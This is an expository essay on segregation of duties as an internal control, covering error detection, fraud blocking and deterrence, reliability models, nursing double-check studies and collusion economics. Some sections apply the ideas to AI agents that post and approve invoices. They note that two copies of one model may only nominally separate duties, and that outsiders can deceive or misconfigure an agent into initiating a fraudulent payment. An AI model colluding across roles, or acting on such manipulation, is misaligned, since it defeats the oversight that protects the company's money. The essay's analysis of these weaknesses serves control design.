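# Error Detection and Fraud Deterrence as Purposes of Segregation of Duties When AI Agents Initiate and Approve

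## What segregation of duties is, and the two reasons given for it

Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people so that no one person controls all of it. The traditional example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Segregation of duties is a standard internal control, one of the procedures managers use to keep an organisation's operations and records in order. Writers on computer security usually call it separation of duty, and banks call a two-person version maker-checker or the four-eyes principle.

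Accountants give two reasons for segregating duties. A second person may notice a mistake that the first made in good faith, and an employee who wants to steal has to avoid being caught by a colleague or recruit one. With human staff, the same division of work serves both purposes, so a finance department seldom needs to know which one it is relying on. Which one it is relying on matters once an organisation gives the separated jobs to software.

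### A supplier payment, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer buys cardboard boxes from a supplier. Someone at the company first creates the vendor by opening a record in the accounting system with the supplier's name, address and bank account. When a bill arrives, someone enters the invoice, which records the amount owed in the books. Someone approves it after comparing it with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy) and the delivery note (what was delivered). Someone then pays the bill by sending money to the bank account in the vendor record. At the end of the month, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the ledger and investigating any difference.

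Approving is authorisation. Entering the invoice and keeping the vendor file are both recording. Paying is custody, since whoever releases the money controls the asset. Reconciling is review. Two of these functions are incompatible if a person who held both could do damage and hide it.

| Steps in one person's hands | What that person could do without help |
|---|---|
| Create the vendor, enter the invoice, approve it | Invent a supplier with a bank account of their own and bill the company for boxes that never existed |
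| Enter the invoice, approve it | Book a genuine bill twice, or for the wrong amount, with nobody placed to notice before the money leaves |
| Create the vendor, pay | Swap a real supplier's bank details for their own just before a payment run |
| Pay, reconcile | Send money out and mark the line on the bank statement as matched |

Inventing a supplier is an ordinary kind of theft. The PCAOB oversees auditors of US public companies, and its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, lists causing a company to pay for goods it never received alongside embezzling receipts. But a clerk can book a bill twice by mistake as easily as on purpose.

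In practice, segregation of duties has gaps. *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (Botha and Eloff, 2001) describes a typical purchasing process in which a stock controller requests goods, a buyer draws up the order and an accountant checks that funds are available. The accounts payable manager approves only orders above 10,000, and the buyer sends smaller ones straight to the supplier.

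### Both reasons in one paragraph

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) gives both reasons for segregation of duties, detecting errors and deterring fraud, in its 2013 internal control framework, which many companies use as their benchmark. Principle 10 covers control activities, the actions that reduce a risk to a level management can accept. Segregation of duties is one of these activities, and it generally separates recording, authorising and approving transactions from handling the related asset. For example, a manager who authorises credit sales should not also keep the customers' accounts or handle their cash, because one person doing all of this could create a fictitious sale that nobody would detect.

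COSO says that once at least two employees share the key responsibilities, fraud requires collusion, meaning cooperation between the separated parties to defeat the split. It also says that mistakes are more likely to be found when more than one person performs or reviews transactions. The fraud claim states a necessary condition, while the error claim is about likelihood, and how far it holds depends on how good the second person is at the job.

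COSO qualifies that condition a few lines earlier, granting that segregation "reduces, but can't absolutely prevent, the possibility of one person acting alone", and that managers can always override controls. Even if no manager interferes, a clerk could enter a made-up invoice and have it approved by someone who passes two hundred invoices in a morning without opening any of them. The fraud would succeed without collusion. A fraudster needs a partner only to the extent that the second person actually looks, so deterring fraud depends on some of the same diligence as catching errors.

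For organisations too small to divide the work, COSO suggests an alternative control. If a salesperson must be able to change the price file, staff outside sales can periodically review what that salesperson changed and why. In the box example, the owner of a ten-person firm might review each month's new vendors and altered bank details.

### Other wordings, and what they leave out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes the equivalent rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, known as the Green Book. The 2025 edition replaced the 2014 edition and took effect with fiscal year 2026. Its two main passages on segregation of duties give slightly different purposes. In a list of common control activities, GAO calls for management to divide duties among different people "to reduce the risk of error, misuse, or fraud". In the paragraph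 devoted to segregation of duties, GAO omits error and gives the purpose as preventing fraud, waste and abuse. Waste includes some carelessness, since GAO defines it as using resources carelessly, extravagantly or to no purpose, but a mistyped invoice amount fits the word poorly.

Computer security began with a broad view of the purpose of segregation of duties and later narrowed it. Botha and Eloff trace the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder, who observed that a system with two keys is more robust than a system with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise it. Accident comes first in that list. In 1987, Clark and Wilson described separation of duty as a way to keep records consistent with the things they represent, by dividing a process into steps and having a different person perform each. Both error and fraud can make records inaccurate, and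 the difference between them hardly matters on this account.

Botha and Eloff say the primary objective of segregation of duties is to prevent fraud and errors, but their rules for software to enforce address only fraud. In their scheme, users, roles, permissions or tasks conflict if the risk of fraud rises when nobody controls how they combine. Two users conflict if they stand to gain by conspiring. For example, two brothers should not approve each other's purchase orders. The scheme would not separate two unrelated clerks who trained together and misread the same kind of invoice in the same way.

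Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". It doesn't mention error, probably because an access-control system can easily check that two different accounts entered and approved an invoice, but can't check that the approver read the invoice.

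### Error and fraud, before and after

Auditing standards separate error from fraud by intent. For the PCAOB, the primary factor is whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) uses the same test and defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. An error is an unintentional misstatement. *Auditors Responsibility to Consider Fraud*, from the Kenyan accountancy institute ICPAK, gives the examples of a mistake in gathering or processing data and an incorrect accounting estimate. The GAO describes fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, but it counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as willful, so a person can commit fraud without knowing for certain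 that a statement is false.

Fraud differs from error in intent, and the books may look identical either way. If the company pays the box supplier's invoice twice, it overpays by the same amount whether the clerk lost track or had agreed to split the surplus with the supplier. But a dishonest clerk may forge a delivery note or falsify an electronic approval to hide the duplicate, while an honest one leaves it where anyone can find it. Audit procedures that work well for detecting error may therefore not work for detecting fraud, as both the PCAOB and the IAASB point out. Similarly, an approver who is good at spotting transposed digits may not be good at spotting forgeries.

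Controls differ in timing as well as in purpose. A preventive control acts before an unwanted event or at the moment it would occur. A detective control finds the event afterwards, and GAO notes that its value depends on how promptly someone corrects what it found. The 2025 Green Book says managers should consider preventive controls first because, it says, they are generally the most cost-efficient and work well against fraud and improper payments. In the supplier payment, approval is preventive and reconciliation is detective, and each can address both error and fraud. The approver may stop a mistyped amount or an invented supplier, while whoever reconciles may discover either one a month later, after the money has gone.

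### Blocking and deterrence

The second reason is commonly called "fraud deterrence", but it covers two effects. The IAASB says managers should emphasise both fraud prevention, which may reduce the opportunities for fraud, and fraud deterrence, which could persuade people not to commit it "because of the likelihood of detection and punishment". A split of duties prevents fraud by blocking it, since one party cannot complete the fraud alone, whatever that party wants. It deters fraud when it makes a party choose not to try.

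A clerk whose account lacks permission to approve invoices is blocked from approving one, regardless of the clerk's debts, temper or honesty. The same clerk is deterred from submitting a false invoice if they think it would probably get past a hurried approver but decide against it after considering dismissal and prosecution. Deterrence therefore requires someone who can foresee a consequence and who minds it. Blocking works only on opportunity, which auditors' "fraud triangle" treats as one of three conditions for fraud, along with pressure and rationalisation.

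COSO's sentence about collusion is about blocking fraud, and its paragraph on segregation does not mention fear of punishment. GAO discusses deterrence elsewhere, under controls aimed at fraud, where it observes that raising the likelihood of detection and prosecution can deter potential perpetrators. Detective controls are useful partly for this reason. A monthly reconciliation cannot block a fraudulent payment made three weeks ago, but a clerk who knows that a colleague will read the bank statement has a reason not to make another.

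### AI agents in the two roles

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as an accounting system's commands. In the supplier payment, an initiating agent might read the emailed invoice, find the purchase order and post the bill. An approving agent then receives the bill with its supporting documents and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts the bill, the payment system releases the money.

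Agents can take on these roles without much redesign because the process has long been partly automated. COSO's 2013 text already includes an automated approval, in which software compares the unit cost on an invoice with the cost on the purchase order, approves the invoice for payment if the difference is within a set tolerance, and otherwise flags it for investigation. Workflow software of the kind Botha and Eloff describe assigns tasks to users with the right role and permissions, and completes some tasks without a human. NIST's rule on minimum access rights covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users". A company that wants an agent to enter invoices can therefore give it an account with the clerk's permissions and send it the clerk's tasks. The company can create a second account, with the approver's permissions, for an agent to approve the invoices.

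AI agents exercise more judgement than a tolerance rule, which only compares two numbers. An agent reads free text, considers a supplier's explanation for a price rise and makes a decision. Earlier software that was also called an agent did much less. *Access Control and Separation of Duty in Agent-Based Workflow Environments*, a 2002 paper by Engelbrecht, Botha and Harmse, describes agents that carried a tax-refund file from one official to the next and selected who should handle it, so that different people prepared, approved and issued the cheque. Those agents enforced segregation of duties among humans but did not initiate or approve refunds themselves.

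The standards only partly address AI. GAO now tells managers to design controls over the data sources and the processing when they rely on AI to inform, influence or execute decisions, and COSO issued guidance on generative AI in 2026. But GAO's Green Book still defines segregation of duties as management dividing duties "among different people".

When AI agents replace people in both roles, the two reasons for segregating duties no longer apply equally. A clerk may steal because of debts or a grudge, and may be deterred by the risk of losing a job or reputation or going to prison. An AI agent has no salary or career to lose, and seems to have none of these motives or fears. If so, segregation of duties cannot deter the agent. Fraud is still possible even if the agent has no reason to steal, because the people around it keep their motives, and IAASB's definition of fraud covers managers,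 employees and outsiders. Someone can deceive or misconfigure an agent so that it initiates a fraudulent payment.

Blocking, by contrast, does not depend on what the blocked party wants. If the accounting system rejects approval commands from the initiating agent's account, it does so whether the agent is a program or a clerk. But blocking also requires a second party that is actually separate and would refuse, and two accounts running copies of one model can satisfy the permission table without meeting either condition. Catching errors requires no motive in anyone, only an approving agent that notices the initiating agent's mistakes.

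How much of the deterrent effect is lost with AI agents depends on whether they are as indifferent to consequences as they seem, which experiments would have to test. A monthly reconciliation, for example, finds past losses and discourages a clerk from causing more. If the prospect of discovery cannot influence an agent, the reconciliation can only find losses after the money has gone.

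## How a second person catches an honest mistake

An approver removes an honest mistake by noticing it. The number that get past depends on how often the clerk errs and how often the approver fails to notice. If a company handles N invoices, the clerk gets a share p of them wrong, and the approver lets through a share m of the wrong ones, then

errors that escape = N × p × m

The share m is the approver's miss rate. Suppose the box manufacturer's clerk enters 10,000 invoices a year and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. An approver with a miss rate of 10% catches 180 of these errors and misses 20. If a third person with the same miss rate then checked the invoices, 2 errors would remain.

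Real checks rarely work this well. People who check each other's work often miss the same things, and some look less carefully when a colleague has already looked.

### Mistakes that mislead both people

The calculation treats the two people's mistakes as independent, meaning that whatever tripped up the clerk has no effect on the approver. Now suppose that a share b of the clerk's errors come from a cause that also misleads the approver, who misses every one of them. The approver misses the rest at the old rate m, so

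overall miss rate = b + (1 − b) × m

If half of the errors have a shared cause (b = 0.5) and the approver misses 10% of the rest (m = 0.1), the overall miss rate is 55%. Out of 200 errors, the approver passes all 100 that have a shared cause and 10 of the other 100, so 110 escape, compared with 20 if none had a shared cause.

A more careful approver would catch few additional errors. Cutting the independent miss rate from 10% to 1% still leaves 101 errors. Keeping that rate at 10% but halving the share of errors common to both parties, to 0.25, leaves 65.

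The manager is unlikely to notice the problem, because the manager sees only the 90 errors that the approver caught. A manager who believes that the approver misses 10% of errors would conclude that the clerk made 100 and that 10 got through.

The most common reason two people make the same mistake is probably a wrong source document. Swain and Guttmann's (1980) *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* describes a highly skilled operator in a simulated reactor accident who ran between sections of a control panel for several minutes, looking for a critical switch, because the written procedure gave the wrong four-digit number for it. A colleague reading the same page would have looked for the same wrong number. Likewise, if a purchase order records the wrong price, a clerk and an approver who both check the invoice against it will accept an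 invoice with that price.

Shared training has a similar effect. If the same supervisor wrongly taught two clerks that a supplier's prices exclude tax, both will add tax that the prices already include.

The approver can also repeat the clerk's mistake. Someone who sees 4,310 already typed beside a smudged invoice will tend to read the smudge as 4,310. Hospital researchers call this a primed check. In an independent check, the second person works out the answer without knowing the first person's. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, distinguish errors that arise within one person from errors with an outside source, such as illegible text. A second person should help with errors of the first kind, since another nurse is unlikely to have the same lapse. For errors with an outside source, they argue, the check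 has to be independent to be of much use. Even an independent check won't help if the text is legible but wrong.

### The reliability models of the 1970s

Accounting researcher Barry Cushing put this mechanism into equations in a 1973 working paper, *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*, and published an article on the subject in 1974. Vasarhelyi (1980) explains in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research* that Cushing used reliability theory, which engineers use to calculate how likely a system is to work from how likely its parts are to work.

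Cushing's formula follows one type of error through one check. In simplified notation, if R₀ is the share of invoices that are right before the check and R₁ the share that are right afterwards,

R₁ = R₀s + R₀(1 − s)d + (1 − R₀)fc

The approver flags a wrong invoice with probability f, and the correction then succeeds with probability c. The approver leaves a correct invoice alone with probability s. If the approver flags it instead, someone recognises the false alarm before changing the invoice with probability d.

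Unlike the simple calculation, this one includes errors that the check introduces. Suppose the approver finds 90% of the errors and always fixes them, but also flags 1% of the sound invoices, and someone recognises nine in ten of those false alarms. R₁ is then 99.7%, or about 30 wrong invoices in 10,000, of which 20 are errors the approver missed and 10 come from false alarms that no one recognised.

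For a series of checks, Cushing used the result of each as the input to the next. To cover several types of error, he multiplied the reliabilities for each type, which gives the chance that an invoice contains no error of any kind. This is correct only if the types of error occur independently. In 1975 Bodnar extended the model to cover human reliability and distinguished checks done in sequence from checks done in parallel. He also questioned the simple multiplication and the assumption of independence, but Vasarhelyi judged that he resolved neither issue satisfactorily.

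Bodnar cited an argument by Carmichael that internal control has to assume independence because, on the common view, it fails when people collude. That argument concerns fraud, and ruling out collusion does not make honest errors independent. Two clerks who would never conspire can still copy a wrong price from the same list.

Vasarhelyi also objected that Cushing's approach did not distinguish between types of control and types of error. In his illustration, batch totals are effective against wrong amounts and incorrect postings, while separation of duties does nothing about them. (A batch total is the sum of a stack of documents, which staff compare before and after entry.) This can be reconciled with COSO's claim that a second person makes mistakes more likely to be found, provided the second person in Vasarhelyi's illustration does a separate job and never looks at the amounts. For example,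 a cashier who pays whatever is on the approved list is a second person in the process but catches no errors in the list.

### Putting numbers on dependence

Nuclear engineers had to estimate how far one person's error makes the next one likelier, because they calculate the chance of an accident from sequences of human actions. Swain and Guttmann's handbook introduced a method with five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations are versions of a single one, which has the same form as the shared-cause formula above. Each level amounts to a choice of b. Applied to the 200 wrong invoices and an approver who independently misses 10%, the levels give these results:

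| Level of dependence | Share b | Overall miss rate | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 10% | 20 |
| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 29 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 22.9% | 46 |
| High | 50% | 55% | 110 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 200 |

The percentages in the second column had no documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. According to Yang and Park, analysts kept using them unchanged for more than four decades.

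Yang and Park turned the equation round to estimate dependence from observed failures. In terms of invoices, if an approver reviews W wrong ones and misses M of them,

b = (M − W × m) ÷ (W × (1 − m))

With 200 wrong invoices, 110 misses and an independent miss rate (m) of 10%, the formula correctly gives b = 0.5. To use it, a company has to know which invoices were wrong, for instance because it planted the errors, and has to estimate m separately. Researchers have measured similar overlaps between language models.

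Yang and Park applied their method to students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated dependence of 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's "moderate" level. These estimates are rough because each rests on one or two trials in which both actions failed, and because they took the independent error rate from another method. The same student also performed both actions in a pair, so the figures do not measure dependence between a clerk and an approver.

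### How much checkers miss

Swain and Guttmann suggested that a checker misses 10% of errors in routine checking with a checklist or written procedure, 20% without one, and 1% when the check involves taking a measurement or doing something else hands-on. When one person reads out instructions and also checks the colleague who carries them out, they assumed the reader misses half the errors. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects.

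Inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1% of items or fewer), when they had to look for several types of defect, and when the work was passive. An approver reading through invoices of which 2% are wrong is in a similar position, so the approver's miss rate may rise as the clerk improves. If better training cut the clerk's errors from 200 to 50, but the approver began to miss 30% of them instead of 10% because they were rarer, the number of undetected errors would fall only from 20 to 15.

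Extra checkers add less than the multiplication predicts. In an experiment by Harris and Chaney, described in the handbook, experienced electronics assembly inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. If the inspections had been independent and equally good, the second would have added about 25%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected extra checkers to add even less in routine plant work, where a third checker may regard the job as make-work, and they advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers.

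### Trials of double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence, because many require two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often nurses complied. They rated only three as good, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients.

The largest trial, by Kruse and colleagues in 1992, covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. The wards switched between single and double checks, with one set of doses double-checked throughout as a control. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. At face value, these rates mean that the second nurse missed 71% of the errors that would have occurred with one, far more than Swain and Guttmann's 10%. But the count of some types of error relied on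 voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all the wards during the study, perhaps because the nurses knew researchers were watching. Kruse's team doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically, according to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*.

Modic and colleagues (2016) assigned five hospital units either to double-check insulin injections or to follow the usual policy, which did not require it. Across 5,238 injections, the odds of an error were 28% lower with double-checking. After the researchers accounted for each nurse giving many injections, the difference shrank to 15% and could have been chance. The comparison also favoured double-checking because the nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other group's errors in patients' records.

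Douglass and colleagues (2018) ran a simulation in which they planted the errors, so they knew exactly what there was to find. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or midazolam, which only one nurse had to check. In each case, both the drug and the dose were wrong.

| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check |
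|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

Double-checking did better at catching both errors, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. With so few pairs, the difference on dose could be due to chance, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy. Nurses found both errors more often when they checked independently than when one primed the other.

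Observational studies are mixed too. In a Finnish hospital, Härkänen and colleagues (2015) watched nurses give 1,058 doses and found the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. But nobody assigned the checks at random, and nurses may double-check more when they are less rushed. In 12 rural US hospitals, 9 of the 10 errors observed with a double check reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 with a single check and 4 of 12 with a barcode scanner. These samples are too small to rank the methods.

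Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that good studies were lacking but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. The disagreement is partly about what the studies tested. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so a weak result could mean that a second look is ineffective or that few nurses did one. Either way, the result is discouraging for a manager who wants to know what an existing approval step achieves, because it reflects how busy people perform checks.

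### Effort and deference

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Cymek (2024) tested for it in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* by having participants search images for rare targets, as in breast cancer screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one inspecting after the other.

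Cymek found no loafing when the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. When they could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so seeing the first answer had some benefit. In both experiments, the pairs together found more targets than people working alone.

An earlier experiment that Cymek reviews is closer to invoice approval. Participants checked a document for errors after someone else had reviewed it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but they did not slacken when the reviewer was less reliable. In another study, researchers told some inspectors that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner found only 66% of the flaws. Those inspectors did as well as others who were told nothing about their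 partner's experience. People seem to adjust their effort to the performance they see, so an approver who has seen few errors in a clerk's work over many years may check it less carefully.

Swain and Guttmann made the same point about nuclear plants. A checker who trusts the operator does not expect an error and often fails to "see" one in plain view. The checker may take extra care with a novice, so Swain and Guttmann halved the miss rate to 5% for that case. Rank can matter even after the checker notices something. Douglass and colleagues saw junior nurses in their simulation leave a senior colleague's error uncorrected.

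Some managers worry that the clerk will also get careless, knowing that someone will check. Swain and Guttmann thought this would rarely, if ever, cancel out the benefit. If the checker misses 10% of errors, the clerk would have to make ten times as many before the company was worse off than with no checker. But if the checker misses 55%, as in the shared-cause case, the clerk's error rate would only have to rise from 2% to a little over 3.6%.

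### Redoing the work and glancing at it

An approver can check an entry by repeating the work or by looking over the result. To repeat the work, the approver uses the original invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note to work out what the company owes, and only then looks at the clerk's entry. An approver who just looks over the result reads the entry and approves it if it seems plausible.

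When hospital staff double-check medication, they often skip repeating the work. In a study of 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, Alsulami and colleagues (2014) found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. In the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed second checks as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the process for a dose that had not changed over three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The nurse was probably correct nearly every time, which is why the habit survives, but such a check would repeat any mistake that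 was already there on Wednesday.

Redoing the work also takes skill, and people with different training notice different things. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates and choosing the right syringe, while physicians were more likely to spot a documented allergy. A nurse and a physician working together would presumably overlook fewer of the same errors than two nurses or two physicians. In accounts payable, a warehouse supervisor who remembers how many boxes arrived may catch an error that a second accounts clerk would miss.

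A second person can catch mistakes even when no one has a reason to cheat. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) excludes sabotage and assumes that all staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests. The method still requires estimates of how often people err and how often a colleague notices.

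## How splitting duties blocks and deters fraud by employees

The rate at which a company's approvers miss honest mistakes is a poor guide to how many frauds they would stop. A clerk is glad when the approver finds an honest mistake, but a clerk who is stealing wants the approver to miss the false invoice and may offer the approver a share of the money.

### The fraud triangle

The fraud triangle goes back to the American criminologist Donald Cressey. For *Other People's Money* (1953), he interviewed prisoners who had accepted positions of trust in good faith and later used them to steal. He concluded that they each had a financial problem they felt unable to tell anyone about, saw that they could solve it secretly by abusing their position, and described the theft to themselves in a way that preserved their self-respect.

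Cressey's secret problem was later broadened to "pressure or incentive", and the accounting professor Steve Albrecht named the model the fraud triangle. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants included the three conditions in its fraud standard, SAS 99. The PCAOB and the IAASB also use them. COSO tells managers to assess all three when they consider the risk of fraud. One of its examples of rationalisation is an employee who calls the money "borrowed" and intends to pay it back.

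Segregation of duties reduces employees' opportunity to commit fraud, but it doesn't remove motives such as debt or feeling underpaid. COSO suggests, for example, that a company with a few staff paying bills at each site could move payments to a central office with greater segregation of duties. COSO also observes that people who steal usually believe nobody will find out, so the opportunity they think they have also matters. A clerk who wrongly believes that the approver reads every delivery note may never try to steal.

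### Objections to the triangle

The triangle is not much use for predicting who will steal. Cressey studied only people who had stolen, so he couldn't tell how many honest employees also had debts, access to money and a ready excuse. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), has the same gap. It reports that 29% of perpetrators had financial difficulties but gives no matching figure for colleagues who stole nothing. Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are stealing, and that 29% of the thieves and 10% of the honest staff have financial difficulties. Then only about 3 of the 102 employees with financial difficulties are thieves. Rationalisation is even harder to use, because an auditor may learn of it only from a confession.

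One reply is that Cressey was trying to explain thefts, not forecast them. He revised his hypothesis when he met prisoners who did not fit it, until he had conditions that he thought every such theft required. A necessary condition can be useful even if it predicts theft poorly. If theft requires an opportunity, removing the opportunity prevents the theft, even if many honest people had the same opportunity.

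Critics also object that Cressey's embezzler acts alone. Splitting duties would easily stop someone with a problem too shameful to share, because the theft would require telling a colleague. But 49% of the cases in ACFE's survey involved two or more people. Defenders of the triangle can correctly answer that each conspirator has a pressure, an opportunity and a rationalisation, but this leaves out the possibility that one conspirator provides the other's rationalisation.

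In 2004, David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson added a fourth element, capability, and called the result the fraud diamond. They argued that many people have an opening for fraud but only some have the position, skill and nerve to use it. Capability could equally count as part of opportunity, since an opening is hardly an opportunity for someone who can't use it. Still, listing it separately draws attention to personal traits that a table of permissions omits. ACFE's examiners reported bullying or intimidation by 11% of perpetrators, and a manager who can frighten the approver can get around the split without sharing the money. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, in *Segregation of duties*, advises organisations to confirm that nobody can bypass the split "even when pressure or coercion is applied".

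### What changes for the thief

Suppose a clerk at a box manufacturer wants to bill the company for boxes that never existed. If a colleague has to approve the invoices, the clerk can't complete the fraud alone.

The clerk can ask the colleague to join in the fraud. If the colleague refuses, the fraud is still blocked, and asking is dangerous because the colleague may tell a manager.

Even if the colleague agrees, the split probably adds to the deterrent, because either person might confess or boast, or the two might fall out over the money.

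### A worked example

Economists since Gary Becker (1968) have often treated the decision to commit a crime as a gamble. Suppose the false invoices would bring in 50,000, getting caught would cost the clerk 200,000 in fines and lost earnings, and a clerk acting alone has a 10% chance of getting caught. Then

expected value alone = 0.9 × 50,000 − 0.1 × 200,000 = +25,000

A clerk who cares only about money would try the fraud. Suppose instead that the clerk needs an approver, who wants half the proceeds. The chance of detection rises to 20%, and there is a 40% chance that the approver reports the clerk for asking, in which case the clerk gets nothing and faces the full penalty.

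expected value with a split = 0.6 × (0.8 × 25,000 − 0.2 × 200,000) − 0.4 × 200,000 = −92,000

Adding the changes one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Clerk's situation | Expected value | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | +25,000 | 90% |
| Gives half the money to an approver | +2,500 | 90% |
| Also faces 20% detection | −20,000 | 80% |
| Also faces a 40% chance that the approver reports | −92,000 | 48% |

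Most of the fall comes from the risk of being reported. Even if the clerk could keep the whole 50,000 and the chance of detection stayed at 10%, a chance of being reported of just over 11% would make the clerk lose on average by asking.

The fraud's chance of success does not depend on the penalty. With no penalty, the clerk would expect to gain 12,000 and would go ahead, but the fraud would still fail 52% of the time. The same would be true of anyone penalties do not influence, which may include AI agents.

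A colleague who refuses but keeps quiet blocks this attempt just as effectively as one who reports it, but deters fraud much less. If the 40% is the chance of a silent refusal, the chance of success is still 48%, but the clerk's expected loss falls from 92,000 to 12,000. The clerk can also ask someone else. With two possible approvers, each 60% likely to agree, the chance of finding a partner is 84% and the chance of success is 67%. A company with many interchangeable approvers may therefore have a weaker block than it thinks.

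The clerk could instead tell nobody and hope that the approver misses the false invoice. Suppose the approver misses 55% of false invoices, and the clerk still faces the original 10% risk of detection on those. If every rejected invoice led to the full penalty, the clerk would lose 76,250 on average. But a false invoice can look like a mistake. If the clerk can apologise for a rejected invoice and carry on, the clerk gains 13,750 on average and can try again next month. To deter this clerk, someone has to find out why the invoice was wrong as well as reject it.

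People may respond to penalties more strongly than such sums imply. In a laboratory bribery game that Abbink and colleagues published in 2002, a corrupt deal carried a 0.3% chance that the players would lose everything they had earned. This risk barely changes the expected value of a bribe but significantly reduced bribery.

Outside the laboratory, the penalty is uncertain. In ACFE's survey, employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in 2008. About 72% of the referrals ended in a conviction, or roughly four in ten of all cases. Among owners and executives, 12% received no punishment from the organisation, compared with 2% of ordinary employees, so executives who know this have less reason to fear punishment.

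### Tirole's model of collusion

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published in a journal in 1986) models what an organisation loses when a supervisor and a subordinate can make a secret deal. The model has an owner (the principal), a worker (the agent) and a supervisor. In Tirole's example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can see only how many parts arrive, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty.

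If secret payments are impossible, the owner can give the supervisor a fixed salary. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so for the cost of that salary the owner learns everything the supervisor knows and can base the worker's pay on the reports.

Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. If a report of faulty parts would cost the worker 100, the worker can offer the supervisor 50 to leave the faulty parts out, and both gain. Making the supervisor's pay depend on the report doesn't help, because the two will choose whichever report earns them the most in total and share the money. The owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

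Tirole points out that this result is extreme. If the owner can observe something else that depends on quality, such as how many customers return the parts, the owner can give the supervisor a reason to be strict by tying pay to it. For the box manufacturer, a stock count by someone outside the accounts department could serve the same purpose, since invented boxes never reach the warehouse.

Tirole thought the secret payment would usually not be money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that managers struggled to get information from them. An approver who passes a friend's doubtful invoice as a favour defeats the split of duties just as a bribed one does, but may not think of it as collusion.

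No court will enforce an agreement to falsify reports, so the parties have to trust each other. Tirole argues that long relationships make this easier, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A company could also rotate its approvers. In ACFE's survey, only 8% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees had job rotation or mandatory holidays, compared with 32% of larger ones. But COSO lists high turnover of accounting staff as a factor that makes fraud more likely. Both can be right if the company moves experienced people between jobs instead of losing them.

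Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to include a worker who pays the supervisor in advance not to check the work. An approver who agrees not to open the delivery notes never has to lie about their contents, and the agreement would be hard to distinguish from ordinary laziness.

### What fraud examiners report

ACFE's survey gives the best-known figures on how often employees collude:

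| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Some of the accomplices were outsiders, so the figures don't show that collusion defeats segregation of duties about half the time. When ACFE asked who else took part, other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29% and customers 11%. A clerk who conspires with a supplier, for example, still has to get the invoice past the approver.

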